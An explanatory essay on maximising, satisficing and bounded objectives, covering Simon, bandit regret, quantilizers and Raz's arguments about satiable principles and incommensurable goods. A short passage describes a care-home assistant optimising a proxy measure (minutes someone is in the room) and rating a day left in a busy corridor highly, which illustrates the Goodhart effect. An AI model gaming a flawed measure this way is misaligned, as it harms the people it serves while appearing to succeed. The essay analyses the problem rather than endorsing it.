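# Maximising, satisficing and bounded objectives for agents with several goods

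## What it means to maximise, to satisfice and to bound an objective

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. On the standard account in economics, a rational agent maximises, meaning it picks an option with the highest score on its measure of value. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a level it counts as good enough, even if a better one is available. Satisficing is one kind of bounded objective, which is any goal or choice rule that limits how much an agent seeks or how strongly the agent pursues it.

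The choice between these approaches gets harder when the agent cares about several goods at once. Company and rest, for instance, are both intrinsic goods, valuable in themselves, and a day has room for only so much of either. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that nobody has to maximise goods of this kind. Some designers of artificial agents also want to limit maximising, but mostly because they distrust the scores that their agents optimise. These two views can lead to rules that look identical, so it is easy to take an argument for one view as support for the other.

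### Three plans for one day

For example, a software assistant might plan a care home resident's day by scoring each possible plan for company and for rest. It has three plans to choose from. Plan X fills the day with visitors and leaves no time for rest, plan Y is a day of undisturbed rest, and plan Z has a modest amount of both.

| Plan | Company | Rest | Sum | At least 4 of each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
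| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | no |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 10 | no |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | yes |

To maximise, the assistant needs a single number for each plan. Turning scores on several goods into one number is called scalarisation, and the simplest method is to add them. X and Y then tie at 10 and Z scores 8, so a maximiser of the sum picks X or Y. Giving company and rest unequal weights doesn't make Z win either (the proof is in the discussion of whether consistency requires a single number). If the assistant instead requires at least 4 of each good, X fails on rest, Y fails on company, and only Z is left.

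Z came last only because the assistant added the scores. All three plans are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every good and better on at least one. Moving from Z to X gains six points of company but loses four of rest, and moving from Z to Y gains six points of rest but loses four of company. Moving between X and Y gives up all of one good for the other.

Picking Z does not by itself make the assistant a satisficer. An agent that maximises the lower of the two scores would also pick Z, since the lower score is 0 for X and Y and 4 for Z. Suppose the assistant then finds a fourth plan that scores 6 on both goods. An agent that maximises either the sum or the lower score would switch to it, but a satisficer with a floor of 4 could take either Z or the new plan.

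### Expected value, reward and policy

The table assumes that the assistant knows how each day will turn out, but usually it will not, because visitors cancel. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. If a plan yields 10 points of company when the visitors come and none when they don't, and they come seven times in ten, its expected value is 7 points of company. Under uncertainty, a maximiser is an agent that picks an option with the highest expected value on its measure.

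In machine learning that measure is often a reward, a number the agent receives after it acts. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, study one of the simplest settings, which resembles a slot machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm gives random rewards with a fixed average that the agent does not know. The agent pulls one arm per round, and its standard objective is to maximise its expected total reward over all the rounds. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has observed so far. One policy, though perhaps not a very good one, is to pull every arm ten times and then stay with the one that gave the highest average reward.

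### Simon's satisficing

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who introduced satisficing, recalled a 1930s field study in Milwaukee in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's recreational facilities. The two agencies' heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims but kept quarrelling over how to split the money between physical maintenance and play supervision. Simon's economics books suggested that they should balance the marginal returns on the two, but they could not, because nobody could measure what an extra dollar spent on either would produce. One administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

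Problems of this sort are the theme of Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947), which described bounded rationality mostly negatively, as rationality that falls short of omniscience. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gave a positive model and examined what maximising requires of an agent. The agent must attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, to maximise expected value, know their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do such computations when a choice is at all complex. He introduced the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in another paper in 1956.

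The 1955 model replaces the fine-grained scale of value with two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. The agent looks through its options, often one at a time, and takes the first that reaches this level. The level can also change, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find, so an agent that keeps failing will eventually find something acceptable.

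Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. He then tried a satisficing method on two positions, looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position and exploring only the replies that bear on it. He had fewer than 100 lines of play to examine in each.

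The same paper contains the rule that picks plan Z. A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, with no common unit for them. Simon therefore let the pay-off be a list of scores instead of one number, and counted it as satisfactory when every score reaches its own minimum. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, give the example of a house buyer who sets separate levels for price, floor size and location, and never has to convert square metres into money. The rule needs no weights, which mattered to Simon because he thought that agents generally do not have them. He acknowledged that the rule cannot guarantee that an acceptable option exists, or that there is only one. If the minimum in the care home were 5 of each good, none of the plans X, Y and Z would pass.

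### A stopping rule or a standard

Simon illustrated an objection to satisficing with the sale of a house. If the seller regards $15,000 as acceptable, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, but surely a rational seller prefers $25,000. One of Simon's replies was that offers may come in sequence, so that the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before finding out whether anyone will offer more. Another was that the two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may be an adequate approximation to a finer scale on which each further dollar adds less value than the one before.

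Neither reply has the seller choosing $16,000 over $25,000 when both offers are available. In the paper's appendix, a seller who receives several acceptable offers on the same day takes the highest. Simon also derived there the best acceptance price for any given day, which equals the sale price the seller can expect from refusing today and setting the best prices on the following days. Setting the acceptance price this way is still maximising, applied to the aspiration level instead of to the offers, and it requires nearly complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers that arrive. In his Nobel lecture, Simon allowed that choice with such moving levels might even be equivalent to optimal choice over the long run, once search costs are counted.

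On this reading, satisficing is a rule for when to stop searching. The agent would gladly take the best option if offered it, but stops early because searching uses resources or because it cannot work out what further searching would bring.

In a second sense, satisficing is a standard by which an option that reaches the level is good enough, even when the agent knows of a better one and could choose it just as easily. Reverdy and colleagues express this contrast mathematically. In the ordinary slot-machine problem, an agent's regret for pulling an arm is the best arm's average reward minus the average of the arm it pulled. Their satisficing version sets a threshold M and, for an arm with average m, defines regret as the larger of M − m and zero. Take three arms with averages of 10, 7 and 4, and a threshold of 6. Ordinary regret is 0, 3 and 6. Thresholded regret is 0, 0 and 2, so the second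 arm is as good as the first by this standard, even if the agent knows all three averages. If M rises to 10, the best average, the two kinds of regret are equal. Reverdy and colleagues also give the example of engineers who have to meet a specification and may not care which of the conforming designs they build.

Much of the economic literature studies how satisficing performs when the best option is hard to find. Artinger and colleagues, who survey more than sixty years of this work, conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It can do better than elaborate methods when nobody can foresee the outcomes or the problem is too large to compute. These findings are good evidence about stopping rules, but they don't settle whether an agent may pass over a better option it knows is available. Raz's arguments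 concern this second question, which moral philosophers debate under the name of moral satisficing. So does the definition of a satisficer at the start, which includes the words "whether or not a better one is available".

### Limits on the goal and limits on the pursuit

Instead of setting a floor under each good, the assistant could bound its objective by capping the scores for company and rest at 4 points each. The capped sums are then 4 for X, 4 for Y and 8 for Z, so an assistant that maximises the capped sum picks Z. It is still a maximiser, but company or rest beyond 4 points adds nothing to the sum. Other designs keep the measure unchanged but maximise it less strictly. Quantilizers, for example, choose at random among the better-scoring actions instead of always choosing the top one.

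A designer might want an agent to pursue its measure less strongly because the measure is usually a proxy, which the agent optimises in place of what its designers want. Organisations often do something similar. Simon listed the replacement of abstract goals with tangible subgoals, whose achievement people can observe and measure, among the ordinary devices of bounded rationality. Suppose the care-home assistant, which cannot observe company directly, counts the minutes in which somebody else is in the room. The count is a fair guide on most days, but a plan that leaves the resident in a busy corridor from morning to evening gets a score of 10 and provides almost no company.

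The problem gets worse as the agent considers more plans. A plan's score on the proxy is its true value plus an error, so an agent that looks for high scores selects for both. The errors may be small among three sensible plans, but among a million plans, many of them strange, the top one may well rank first because of a large error. The loss of true value from optimising a proxy too hard is called the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A floor doesn't reliably prevent this, because the corridor plan meets a minimum of 4 for company as easily as a real visit does.

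### Two reasons for not maximising

An agent with several goods might have two separate reasons not to maximise. First, even if the assistant could measure company and rest perfectly, the goods themselves may not require it to seek as much as possible, and a day with enough of both may be fully acceptable. Second, the measure may be flawed. More real company may always be better, but if the assistant counts minutes in a room instead, maximising that count does harm.

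Either reason can hold without the other. A sensor that could tell a conversation from a crowded corridor would weaken the argument from the faulty measure but not the argument from several goods. The effort of searching, which Simon relied on heavily, is different from both. It gives an agent a reason to stop looking, but a maximiser that takes this effort into account will stop too.

Different evidence bears on each reason. Raz's arguments and the dispute over moral satisficing concern the goods. Theorems about whether a consistent agent must act as though it maximised a single number also concern the goods, because a sound theorem of that kind would constrain the agent whatever its goods were like. Proofs about incomplete measures and the case for quantilizers concern the faulty measure. Most experiments with simulated agents do too, since an experimenter who specifies both the proxy and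 the true value can calculate how much an agent loses by optimising the proxy. Tests of language models can show how a trained system handles several goals and where its measure produces the wrong behaviour, but they cannot establish whether company is something to have as much of as possible. Caps and target ranges are harder to assign to one reason, because a designer can adopt the same cap for either. When a capped agent does well in an experiment, the result may show only that the measure was poor.

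## Raz's argument that goods need not be maximised

Raz developed his case against maximising over nearly two decades. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he claimed that people can completely fulfil the basic principles of morality, after which those principles give them nothing more to do. In *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001), he distinguished respect for a value, which everyone owes, from active engagement with it, which is optional. In a 2004 essay, he argued against the idea that promoting value is the only thing anyone has reason to do.

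### Principles that people can completely fulfil

Raz called principles satiable when "the demands the principles impose can be perfectly met" (quoted in Huseby 2017). Once people have met those demands, nothing that happens or might have happened would satisfy the principles to a higher degree. Suppose a care home with thirty residents has a principle that each should have a bed. Thirty beds satisfy it completely, and a thirty-first makes no difference. A principle of providing as many beds as possible is insatiable, because somebody could always add one more.

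A diminishing principle gives weaker reasons the closer people come to fulfilling it. The reason to feed someone is very strong when she is starving and slight when she has only missed afternoon tea. A principle can be diminishing without being satiable. If a resident's first hour of company in a week counts for 1, the second for ½, the third for ¼ and so on, the total approaches 2 but never reaches it, and another hour always satisfies the principle a little more. The principle about beds is satiable but not diminishing, since the thirtieth resident's claim to a bed is as strong as the first's.

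The strength of the reason diminishes, which is different from the size of the benefit diminishing. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* starts from a case of Thomas Nagel's that separates the two. A parent has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful handicap. The family could move to a city where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the first would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other child would from the city, but he still thinks it more urgent to help the second child, and he called the move to the city an egalitarian decision. Raz explained priorities of this kind differently. On his account, the worse-off child's greater need is what matters, whether or not anybody else is doing better.

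Raz claimed that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are diminishing and satiable. If he was right, each can be fully met, and none requires us to produce as much as possible of something that has no upper limit. He acknowledged that he could show only that one popular candidate for a fundamental principle has both properties.

Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, reports that Raz thought the principle that one should make people happy was satiable, and the principle of maximising pleasure insatiable. The difference is easiest to see if happiness means a condition of someone's life as a whole. A resident who likes how she spends her days and sees the people she loves is already happy in this sense. A slice of cake would give her pleasure without making her happier. Pleasure has no obvious ceiling, so another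 slice, or a better one, could always give her more.

Raz criticised the utilitarian tradition, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, for interpreting the principle about happiness as the principle about pleasure. This turns a task that people could in principle finish into one that nobody could. Scanlon (2023), in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, suggests why the mistake is tempting. If pleasure were the only thing good in itself, the basic response to goodness would be to produce more of it. Philosophers who no longer believe pleasure is the only good may still assume the correct theory has the same structure.

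One example is weak support for a claim about every fundamental principle. Relieving suffering looks satiable, since suffering can't fall below zero, but the pursuit of knowledge doesn't, because it is hard to imagine people knowing everything worth knowing. Raz could answer that the pursuit of knowledge is not among the foundations of morality, but a person who cares about knowledge for its own sake would still have a good that satiability doesn't limit.

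### The flat-curve reply

A maximiser can accept everything Raz wrote about happiness and still maximise, by treating a satiable good as one whose value stops rising at some point. For example, the happiness principle could be scored from 0, when nobody is happy, to 1, when everybody is. An agent that maximises this score has no reason to do more once the score reaches 1, because no option scores higher.

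Diminishing principles are no harder to accommodate, since their curve bends before it flattens. Suppose, in Nagel's case, that the healthy child's life would go from 20 to 30 in the suburb and the other child's from 4 to 10 in the city. A maximiser of the plain total picks the suburb, because a gain of 10 is larger than a gain of 6. A maximiser of the sum of the square roots picks the city, because √10 − √4, about 1.16, is larger than √30 − √20, about 1.01. Shields uses Raz's idea to argue that reasons for benefiting people shift once they have enough. Huseby reports a similar thought from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who suggested that giving priority to the worse off amounts to many small shifts of this sort, so that a theory with a single shift, like Shields's, is a minimal version of the same view.

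This reply succeeds against the argument from satiable principles taken alone. Satiability limits how much there is to achieve, but it doesn't permit anyone to do less than they could while the principle is still unfulfilled. Since a great many people are unhappy, trying to fulfil the happiness principle as far as possible will lead to much the same behaviour as maximising the capped score.

Raz's argument still counts against utilitarians who hold that more pleasure is always better. It also matters when there are several goods. Suppose each plan for the resident's day gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for how fully it meets her need for company and one for how fully it meets her need for rest. A plan that scores 1 on both ranks highest under any positive weights, so nobody has to decide how much company is worth in units of rest. If no plan scores 1 on both, the maximiser needs weights,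 and Raz denied that suitable weights always exist because he thought that some goods cannot be ranked against each other.

### The promotion of value thesis

Raz agreed with many maximisers that reasons depend on value. In *Raz on Reasons, Reason, and Rationality*, Chang (2013) describes him as holding that a fact is a reason for an action because it establishes that the action has some value. This view seems to lead to maximising. If an action's value provides the reason to do it, then more value should provide more reason, and a person should have most reason to do the action with the most value.

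This reasoning leads to what Raz, in the 2004 essay, called the promotion of value thesis, which holds that the only thing we have reason to do is promote value. He thought the thesis was most naturally read as saying that people should do what is most good, a much stronger claim than that they should only do things that are good. He rejected the inference from the weaker claim to the stronger one. A resident who spends the afternoon playing cards has a reason to play, because the game is worth playing. The conclusion that she should play only if nothing else she could do would be worth more requires a further premise.

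One candidate for the further premise is that reasons add up, so that two reasons for an action make a stronger case than either alone. Everybody has to allow some exceptions. If a doctor recommends an antibiotic because it will cure an infection, the patient can cite both the recommendation and the cure as reasons to take it. But the recommendation matters only because of the cure, so counting both would count the same thing twice. Raz discussed such exceptions under the heading of dependent reasons.

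Raz argued that this exception does not save the premise. People have a duty not to murder, whatever the law is and whatever they have promised. A morally acceptable law is also a reason to do as it requires, and a promise is a reason to keep it. Yet somebody who lives under a law against murder and has promised not to murder doesn't seem to have a stronger reason to refrain than somebody with neither. A maximiser could stretch the definition of a dependent reason to cover these cases. Raz replied that the premise is still false under a relatively formal definition, and that any further exceptions would rest on substantive judgements about value. The maximiser would then have to decide what matters, and how, before adding anything up.

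Perhaps the reason not to murder is already as strong as a reason can be. Raz noticed that, without further assumptions, the reason not to kill one person would then be as strong as the reason not to kill a million. He allowed that this might be true, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks that more value always means more reason.

Raz half acknowledged a limit of this argument in a note. Some maximisers analyse reasons in terms of expected utility, and the expected utility of two events together need not equal the sum of their separate utilities. For example, a second ticket for the same seat adds nothing for a person going to a concert alone. A maximiser of this kind evaluates each outcome as a whole, and can say that a promise not to murder adds little to an outcome in which the person was never going to murder anyone. Raz's cases show that counting up reasons is a poor way to find the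 best option, but not that an agent who has found the best option may choose another.

Raz also objected more broadly to the idea that more value means more reason. Scanlon credits him with the point that a reason has no fixed weight, since the same consideration can be conclusive in one situation and not in another. In 2016 Raz explicitly rejected the thesis that the weight of a reason is proportional to the value of what it is a reason for. If he was right, measuring the good at stake is not enough to determine how strong a reason is. But a maximiser who ranks whole outcomes can accept this about single considerations and still hold that there is always more reason to choose the better outcome.

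### Friends and projects

Friendship is a harder case for the thesis, because it is odd to treat friendship as a quantity to increase. When a man visits a sick friend out of friendship, the friendship is part of his reason. But Raz pointed out that he is there because his friend is ill, and need not be visiting for the sake of the friendship, as he would be if he worried that it might fade.

In his earlier work, Scanlon used friendship to argue against the idea that value is to be promoted. Hurka, in *Value and Friendship*, quotes Scanlon's remark that nobody would show how much he valued friendship "if he betrayed a friend in order to make several new ones". A person who values friendship has reasons above all to be a good friend, for instance by being loyal and keeping in touch. In his 2023 paper, Scanlon adds that a reason of loyalty depends on the person who would benefit being one's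 friend, and not just on the fact that somebody would benefit.

A maximiser can try to capture this by treating betrayal as a great evil. If a betrayal counts for −10 and a new friendship for +3, betraying one friend to gain four scores +2, so the penalty has to be larger. But enough new friendships will outweigh any finite penalty, unless the friendships are worth less and less. Even an infinite penalty does not settle whether someone should betray a friend to stop two strangers from betraying theirs. The maximiser does better to let values vary with the agent, so that each person's own betrayals count for more in that person's scoring. Raz knew of this device and regarded it as a modification of the thesis. It keeps the form of maximising but gives up the idea of a single total of good that everybody has reason to increase.

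Scheffler, in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, extends the argument from friends to personal projects. Someone who values a project for its own sake, such as restoring an old boat, sees it as giving her reasons that she would not have if the project were not hers. Scheffler takes this to support Raz, and even to show that the link between value and reasons has anti-maximising implications. If her reasons depended only on how much good she could do, she would have to abandon the boat whenever she could take up a slightly more valuable project, and it would be hard to say that she had ever valued the boat project for its own sake.

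Donald Regan, a philosopher who defends the promotion of value, challenges this picture where it is weakest, in its treatment of strangers. Scanlon reports him as arguing that we have reason to care about the lives of people we have no tie to only because what happens in those lives can make the world better or worse. Scanlon thinks that goodness itself does not supply the reason. On his view, calling something good means that it has other properties, such as being pleasant, which give people reasons to promote it, or perhaps to admire it or respond in some other way. This allows for reasons to help strangers without a general duty to maximise, but it leaves open how much help those reasons require.

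A maximiser can also concede that people should rarely think about promoting value, because friends who were always calculating would be bad friends and there would be less friendship. Raz accepted that people sometimes conform to their reasons better when those reasons do not guide them, and that people best avoid some wrongs by never considering them. But he held that this usually gives people an additional, instrumental reason to follow some other rule, and leaves the original reasons in place.

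The maximiser may then treat the promotion of value as a test of which actions are justified, without claiming that it tells people what reasons they have. Raz's own theory offered a quick answer. As Owens (2012) explains in a review of *From Normativity to Responsibility*, Raz held that a normative reason, one that counts in favour of an action, must be able to guide the person who has it. But he relied here on a weaker assumption, that a principle for justifying actions has to fit with an account of reasons. Suppose the man's friendship gives him sufficient reason to visit, but by chance he would have done slightly more good by staying at home and answering the telephone. On the maximiser's test his visit was unjustified, even though he acted for sufficient reasons. If he had happened to do the most good, his visit would have been justified by luck. Raz thought that no acceptable principle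 could have this result. A committed maximiser will deny that the man's reasons were sufficient, so the objection persuades mainly those who already think they were.

### Respect and engagement

It might be wrong to ignore value even if we do not have to promote it. In *Value, Respect, and Attachment* Raz distinguished between respecting something valuable and engaging with it. Respecting it means recognising its value in how one thinks and speaks of it, and not destroying it. There is also some reason to help preserve it. Engaging with it means taking part in it in a suitable way, such as by reading a novel, climbing a mountain or spending time with a friend. Raz thought that everyone must respect everything of value but may choose which valuable things to engage with, even though engagement is how the value of most things is realised.

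Raz's argument against maximising follows from the difference between respecting a good and engaging with it. Someone who never learns the cello does nothing wrong, so long as she does not disparage cellists or damage their instruments. Since respect consists largely of not doing things, she can respect music, chess, mountaineering and countless other goods at once, though she can engage with only a few of them in her lifetime. If value required everyone to produce or enjoy as much of it as possible, it would require engagement, and nearly everyone would fail to meet that requirement for nearly every good.

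Raz thought that novels and mountains are valuable for everybody, so their value is not a matter of taste. But people differ in which valuable things attract them, and he thought this was enough to explain why their lives can reasonably differ so much. On this view, a person with no attachment to anything would be badly off, no matter how scrupulously she respected what others loved.

A maximiser could welcome this variety, since people usually do best at what attracts them, and a world may contain more value if people specialise than if they dabble. The maximiser and Raz disagree when someone is attracted to the less valuable option. For example, a gifted cellist might prefer to be a gardener, though she is only fair at gardening. If she would enjoy both lives equally and her music would benefit other people more, the maximiser must recommend the cello. On Raz's view, she may choose gardening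 as long as she respects the value of music.

A 2003 review of Raz's *Engaging Reason* explains that on his theory, valuable things give reasons for action to those able to engage with them in the right way. The cellist is exceptionally able to engage with music, so she has a reason to play, and perhaps a better one than most people have. Raz's view of what reasons do partly explains why she may still choose gardening. In *From Normativity to Responsibility* (2011), quoted by Chang, he wrote that their primary significance is "to make certain responses eligible, appropriate". Her reason to play the cello makes playing sensible, but it doesn't by itself make gardening a mistake.

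That can't be the whole answer, because some reasons do more than make an action eligible. A swimmer who sees a child drowning in shallow water has a reason to pull her out, and it would be wrong to treat the rescue as just one sensible option among several. Respect explains part of the difference, since everyone must help to preserve the child's life but nobody is obliged to make a career of the cello. Raz's argument about the choice between cello and garden also depends on the claim that the better music does not make the musician's life the better option overall. He defended this claim by arguing that such options often cannot be ranked. Without it, the maximiser can say that the cellist has two eligible options and ought to take the better one.

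Chang's general criticism of Raz's method applies here. She writes that he tends to set out his own picture of reasons and hope that the reader will find it compelling, when he could do more to answer rival views using assumptions that both sides share. Raz's distinction between respect and engagement fits how most people think about hobbies, careers and friendships, but a maximiser who thinks that most people are mistaken about these things will find little in it to change her mind.

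### Three lives or two

Respect for what is valuable includes reasons to preserve it, and here the number of things preserved seems to matter again. Raz tested this on a lifeguard who can reach either a group of three drowning people or a group of two, but not both. Nearly everyone thinks the lifeguard should save the three. The usual explanation, as Edward sets it out, is that nobody has a reason to do the impossible, so the lifeguard must choose between the groups, and three lives are worth more than two. This explanation relies on a small amount of maximising, and Raz wanted to reach the same conclusion without it.

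Raz considers the five people separately. Each life is equally valuable, so the lifeguard has reason to save all five. She cannot, but partly complying with reason is better than not complying at all, and the closer she gets to full compliance the better. Saving three gets her closer than saving two. She never adds up the value of the lives and compares totals.

In a short draft paper, Edward argues that this explanation is inconsistent with satiable foundations. He suggests that the obvious reason to think fundamental principles are satiable is that people only ought to do what they can do, so they could always completely fulfil morality's basic principles. But Raz's lifeguard has a reason to save all five, which she cannot do. Edward concludes that once Raz allows impossible demands of reason, he has to be open to insatiable fundamental principles.

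The objection seems to confuse two ways in which a demand can go unmet. The lifeguard can't save all five people because she is alone and the groups are far apart. With a colleague on the other side of the bay, the demand could be met, and once all five were ashore there would be nobody left to save. An insatiable principle, by contrast, can never be completed under any circumstances. Edward expects a reply like this and answers that Raz could not accept one sort of demand and reject the other, but he gives no argument for this. Raz also didn't have to base satiability on the rule that people ought to do only what they can. In 1986 he supported it with the example of a principle that has a natural end.

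The lifeguard case raises a different difficulty. When full compliance is impossible, Raz's lifeguard must get as close to it as she can, and ranking her options by how many of the five people they save gives the same order as ranking them by the total value of the lives saved. On Raz's account too, she would be wrong to save the two because two was good enough. So he did not think people may always stop short of the best they could do.

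Dougherty (2013), in *Rational Numbers*, also avoids adding up value. He argues that morality requires people to want each stranger's survival for its own sake, and that rationality then requires them to achieve as many of those ends as possible. Like Raz, he explains why the lifeguard should save the three without claiming that she must produce the most good, but his explanation still relies on achieving as many ends as possible.

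Once all five people are safe, Raz's lifeguard has complied fully, but someone who aims to increase the total value of lives could still look for ways to add to it. The case is unusually simple because the five claims are of one kind and equally strong, so saving three people is clearly closer to full compliance than saving two. The care-home assistant has no such count to rely on. If the resident cannot have all the company and all the rest she needs, the assistant cannot use closeness to full compliance to decide which she should go without, unless it already knows how to compare them.

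## Raz on choosing between goods that cannot be ranked

The lifeguard could compare her options by counting lives. Raz thought that many other choices allow no such count, and that some options cannot be ranked against each other. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he called two options incommensurable when it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*).

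Other philosophers call options incommensurable when they merely lack a common unit of measurement. Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that nobody can say how many slices of apple pie a lifetime achievement is worth, but it is clear which adds more to a person's well-being. Options that are incommensurable in Raz's sense also have no order.

### The small-improvement test

Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose the legal career pays £70,000 a year and, after careful thought, she judges that neither career is better than the other. The two may still not be equally good. If they were, a legal career paying £71,000 would be better than the clarinettist's, because it is better than the one paying £70,000. But she may reasonably think that the extra £1,000 doesn't settle the matter. In that case the original two careers were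 not equally good, and since neither was better, they are incommensurable.

A much larger rise might settle the choice, though Grant argues in *Judging Without Scales* (2014) that even a large improvement can fail to make an option the uniquely correct one. Some careers can still be ranked. A fine career in music is better than a miserable legal career with hardly any clients, even if the bad lawyer occasionally protects somebody's rights. The philosopher Donald Regan took such comparisons as a sign that the two careers share a common measure. But ranking some pairs of careers does not show that every pair can be ranked.

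Regan also held that any two things, if described fully enough, are either equal in intrinsic value or one has more of it. On his view, the person choosing a career doesn't know which career is better. Chang answers with a case that ignorance doesn't seem to explain. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to her at that moment. She finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. It would be odd to insist that one of them really tastes better to her and she has failed to notice. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain every case, although a person can be wrong about much more when choosing a career than when choosing a dessert.

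### Refusing to sell a friendship

Raz thought that part of having some goods is refusing to rank them against each other, which philosophers call constitutive incommensurability. Suppose a stranger offers a woman a large sum to leave her husband for a month. Most people would indignantly refuse such an offer, yet many of them would accept a well-paid job that kept them away from home for just as long. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, explains that Raz attributed the difference to what each exchange symbolises. On his view, work and companionship are both ingredients of a life that people may balance in their own way, but taking cash for staying away treats companionship as something with a price.

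Chang reconstructs Raz's next step as an argument by elimination. The woman's refusal expresses a high regard for companionship, so she can't believe that it is worth less than the money or exactly as much. She can't believe that it is worth more either, because then she should be willing to buy companionship at that price, and she would refuse to do that too. The only belief left is that the two are incommensurable. Raz concluded that only people who believe this are capable of having friends or spouses. He did not mean that friendship is worth more than any sum of money. In his view, someone who prefers money makes no mistake but cannot have friends.

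The elimination is too quick. A person can think that a friendship is worth far more than money and still not try to buy one, because what she bought would not be a friendship. Chang adds that a good friend can surely believe that her friendship is worth more than a dollar. Being willing to sell a friend for a dollar would show that a person never had any friends, but it is hard to see how giving a philosopher the wrong answer could show this if she had never considered whether friendship and money are comparable.

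These objections succeed against the claim about belief, but Raz can still make the narrower point that being a friend rules out certain trades. The stranger's offer and the distant job may involve the same money and the same time apart, so a maximiser that scores only these must treat them alike. To tell them apart, it would also have to score what each exchange means to the people involved. The case of the two careers doesn't depend on any of this.

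### Reason and the will

Raz thought that incommensurable options were everywhere, and this led him to defend the classical conception of how people act over the rationalist one, a contrast that Bridges (2023) sets out in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*. On the rationalist conception, a person typically does something because she thinks it has the strongest reason in its favour. On the classical conception, reasons typically make several options eligible, meaning that it would be reasonable to choose any of them. The person then chooses one by exercising her will, which is Raz's name for the ability to choose and perform intentional actions.

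Raz started from what he called the basic belief, that people usually have several options they could reasonably either take or pass up. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, reconstructs his argument from this belief. If one option had the most reason in its favour, it would be the only reasonable choice. Exact ties would leave several reasonable choices, but they are too rare to account for the range of choice that people have every day. Most of that range must therefore come from incommensurability. Chang notes that people who think all these options are comparable can also accept the basic belief, if they think options can compare in some way other than being better, worse or equal.

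Raz denied that desires provide reasons. On his view, the value of the music is a reason to play the clarinet, and a person's wanting to play adds no further reason. Desires therefore cannot supply the missing ranking, as a rationalist might have hoped they would. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, takes this denial to be central to Raz's argument, because only desires seem able to rank nearly all of a person's options.

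The rationalist also worries that if the clarinettist saw no stronger reason to choose music than law, she can't explain why she chose music over law, and her choice should be a mystery to her. Raz replied that her reasons explain part of what she did, because they show what was worthwhile about music, and that her will explains the rest. Bridges thinks this concedes too much. Someone who says she drove downtown to get a haircut has explained her trip, and it often doesn't matter why she didn't take the train. If he is right, an action can make sense without an explanation of why the person didn't do something else, and Raz can keep the basic belief without using the will to fill a gap in the explanation.

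Raz was less clear about what the will contributes. In one of his examples, a person has incommensurable reasons for eating a banana and a pear. Raz thought he should eat whichever he wants, and that if he wants the banana, eating the pear would be irrational. This is puzzling if both are eligible. Chang considers whether wanting the banana is an extra reason to eat it, but that conflicts with Raz's view of desires. She thinks he more likely meant that wanting the banana is like having decided on it, so taking the pear without a reason to reconsider would go against the person's own decision. On that reading, the will settles the choice without making the banana the better option.

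### Undefeated options

A maximiser needs a number for each option, and no numbers fit the two careers as Raz describes them. Neither career is better, so neither can have the higher number, and both must have the same one, say 50. The legal career with the pay rise is better than the one without, so it needs a higher number, say 51. But then it also scores higher than the clarinettist's career, although in Raz's description the rise does not make the legal career the better of the two. Any other choice of numbers fails in the same way. An agent could assign numbers anyway and maximise them, but the resulting ranking of the two careers would come from the numbers rather than from the goods.

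Raz required people to choose an undefeated option, meaning one for which no available alternative is supported by stronger reasons. Elson notes that an agent with a finite number of options always has at least one undefeated option, as long as the "better than" relation has no cycles. Suppose the law firm lets the person choose between £70,000 and £71,000 for the same work. The legal career at £71,000 and the clarinettist's career are both undefeated, but the legal career at £70,000 is defeated by the same career at £71,000. She would be acting against reason if she knowingly took the lower salary, even though the legal career at that salary is no worse than the clarinettist's. A satisficer who counted any successful career paying at least £65,000 as good enough could take the lower salary.

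Likewise, the gifted cellist may take up gardening only if that option is undefeated. Raz's appeal to incommensurability therefore explains why a person may have many acceptable options, but not why she may pass over one she knows to be better.

In the care home, plan Z has 4 points each of company and rest, so a plan with 6 of each defeats it if the resident would still benefit from more of both. But checking for Pareto-efficiency will not find every defeated plan. A day with 10 points of company and no rest is Pareto-efficient even when the alternative has 9 of each, though it is clearly the worse day. To follow Raz's rule, the assistant would need to know which goods each plan provides and which trade-offs are clearly bad.

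Raz focuses on the strength of a person's reasons, which need not match the merits of the things she chooses. In his example, someone has most reason to watch a mediocre comedy even though an Italian realist film has greater value overall. Chang replies that the comedy is the better option once it is clear that what matters is an amusing and relaxing evening. On either description, the viewer isn't settling for less than she has reason to choose.

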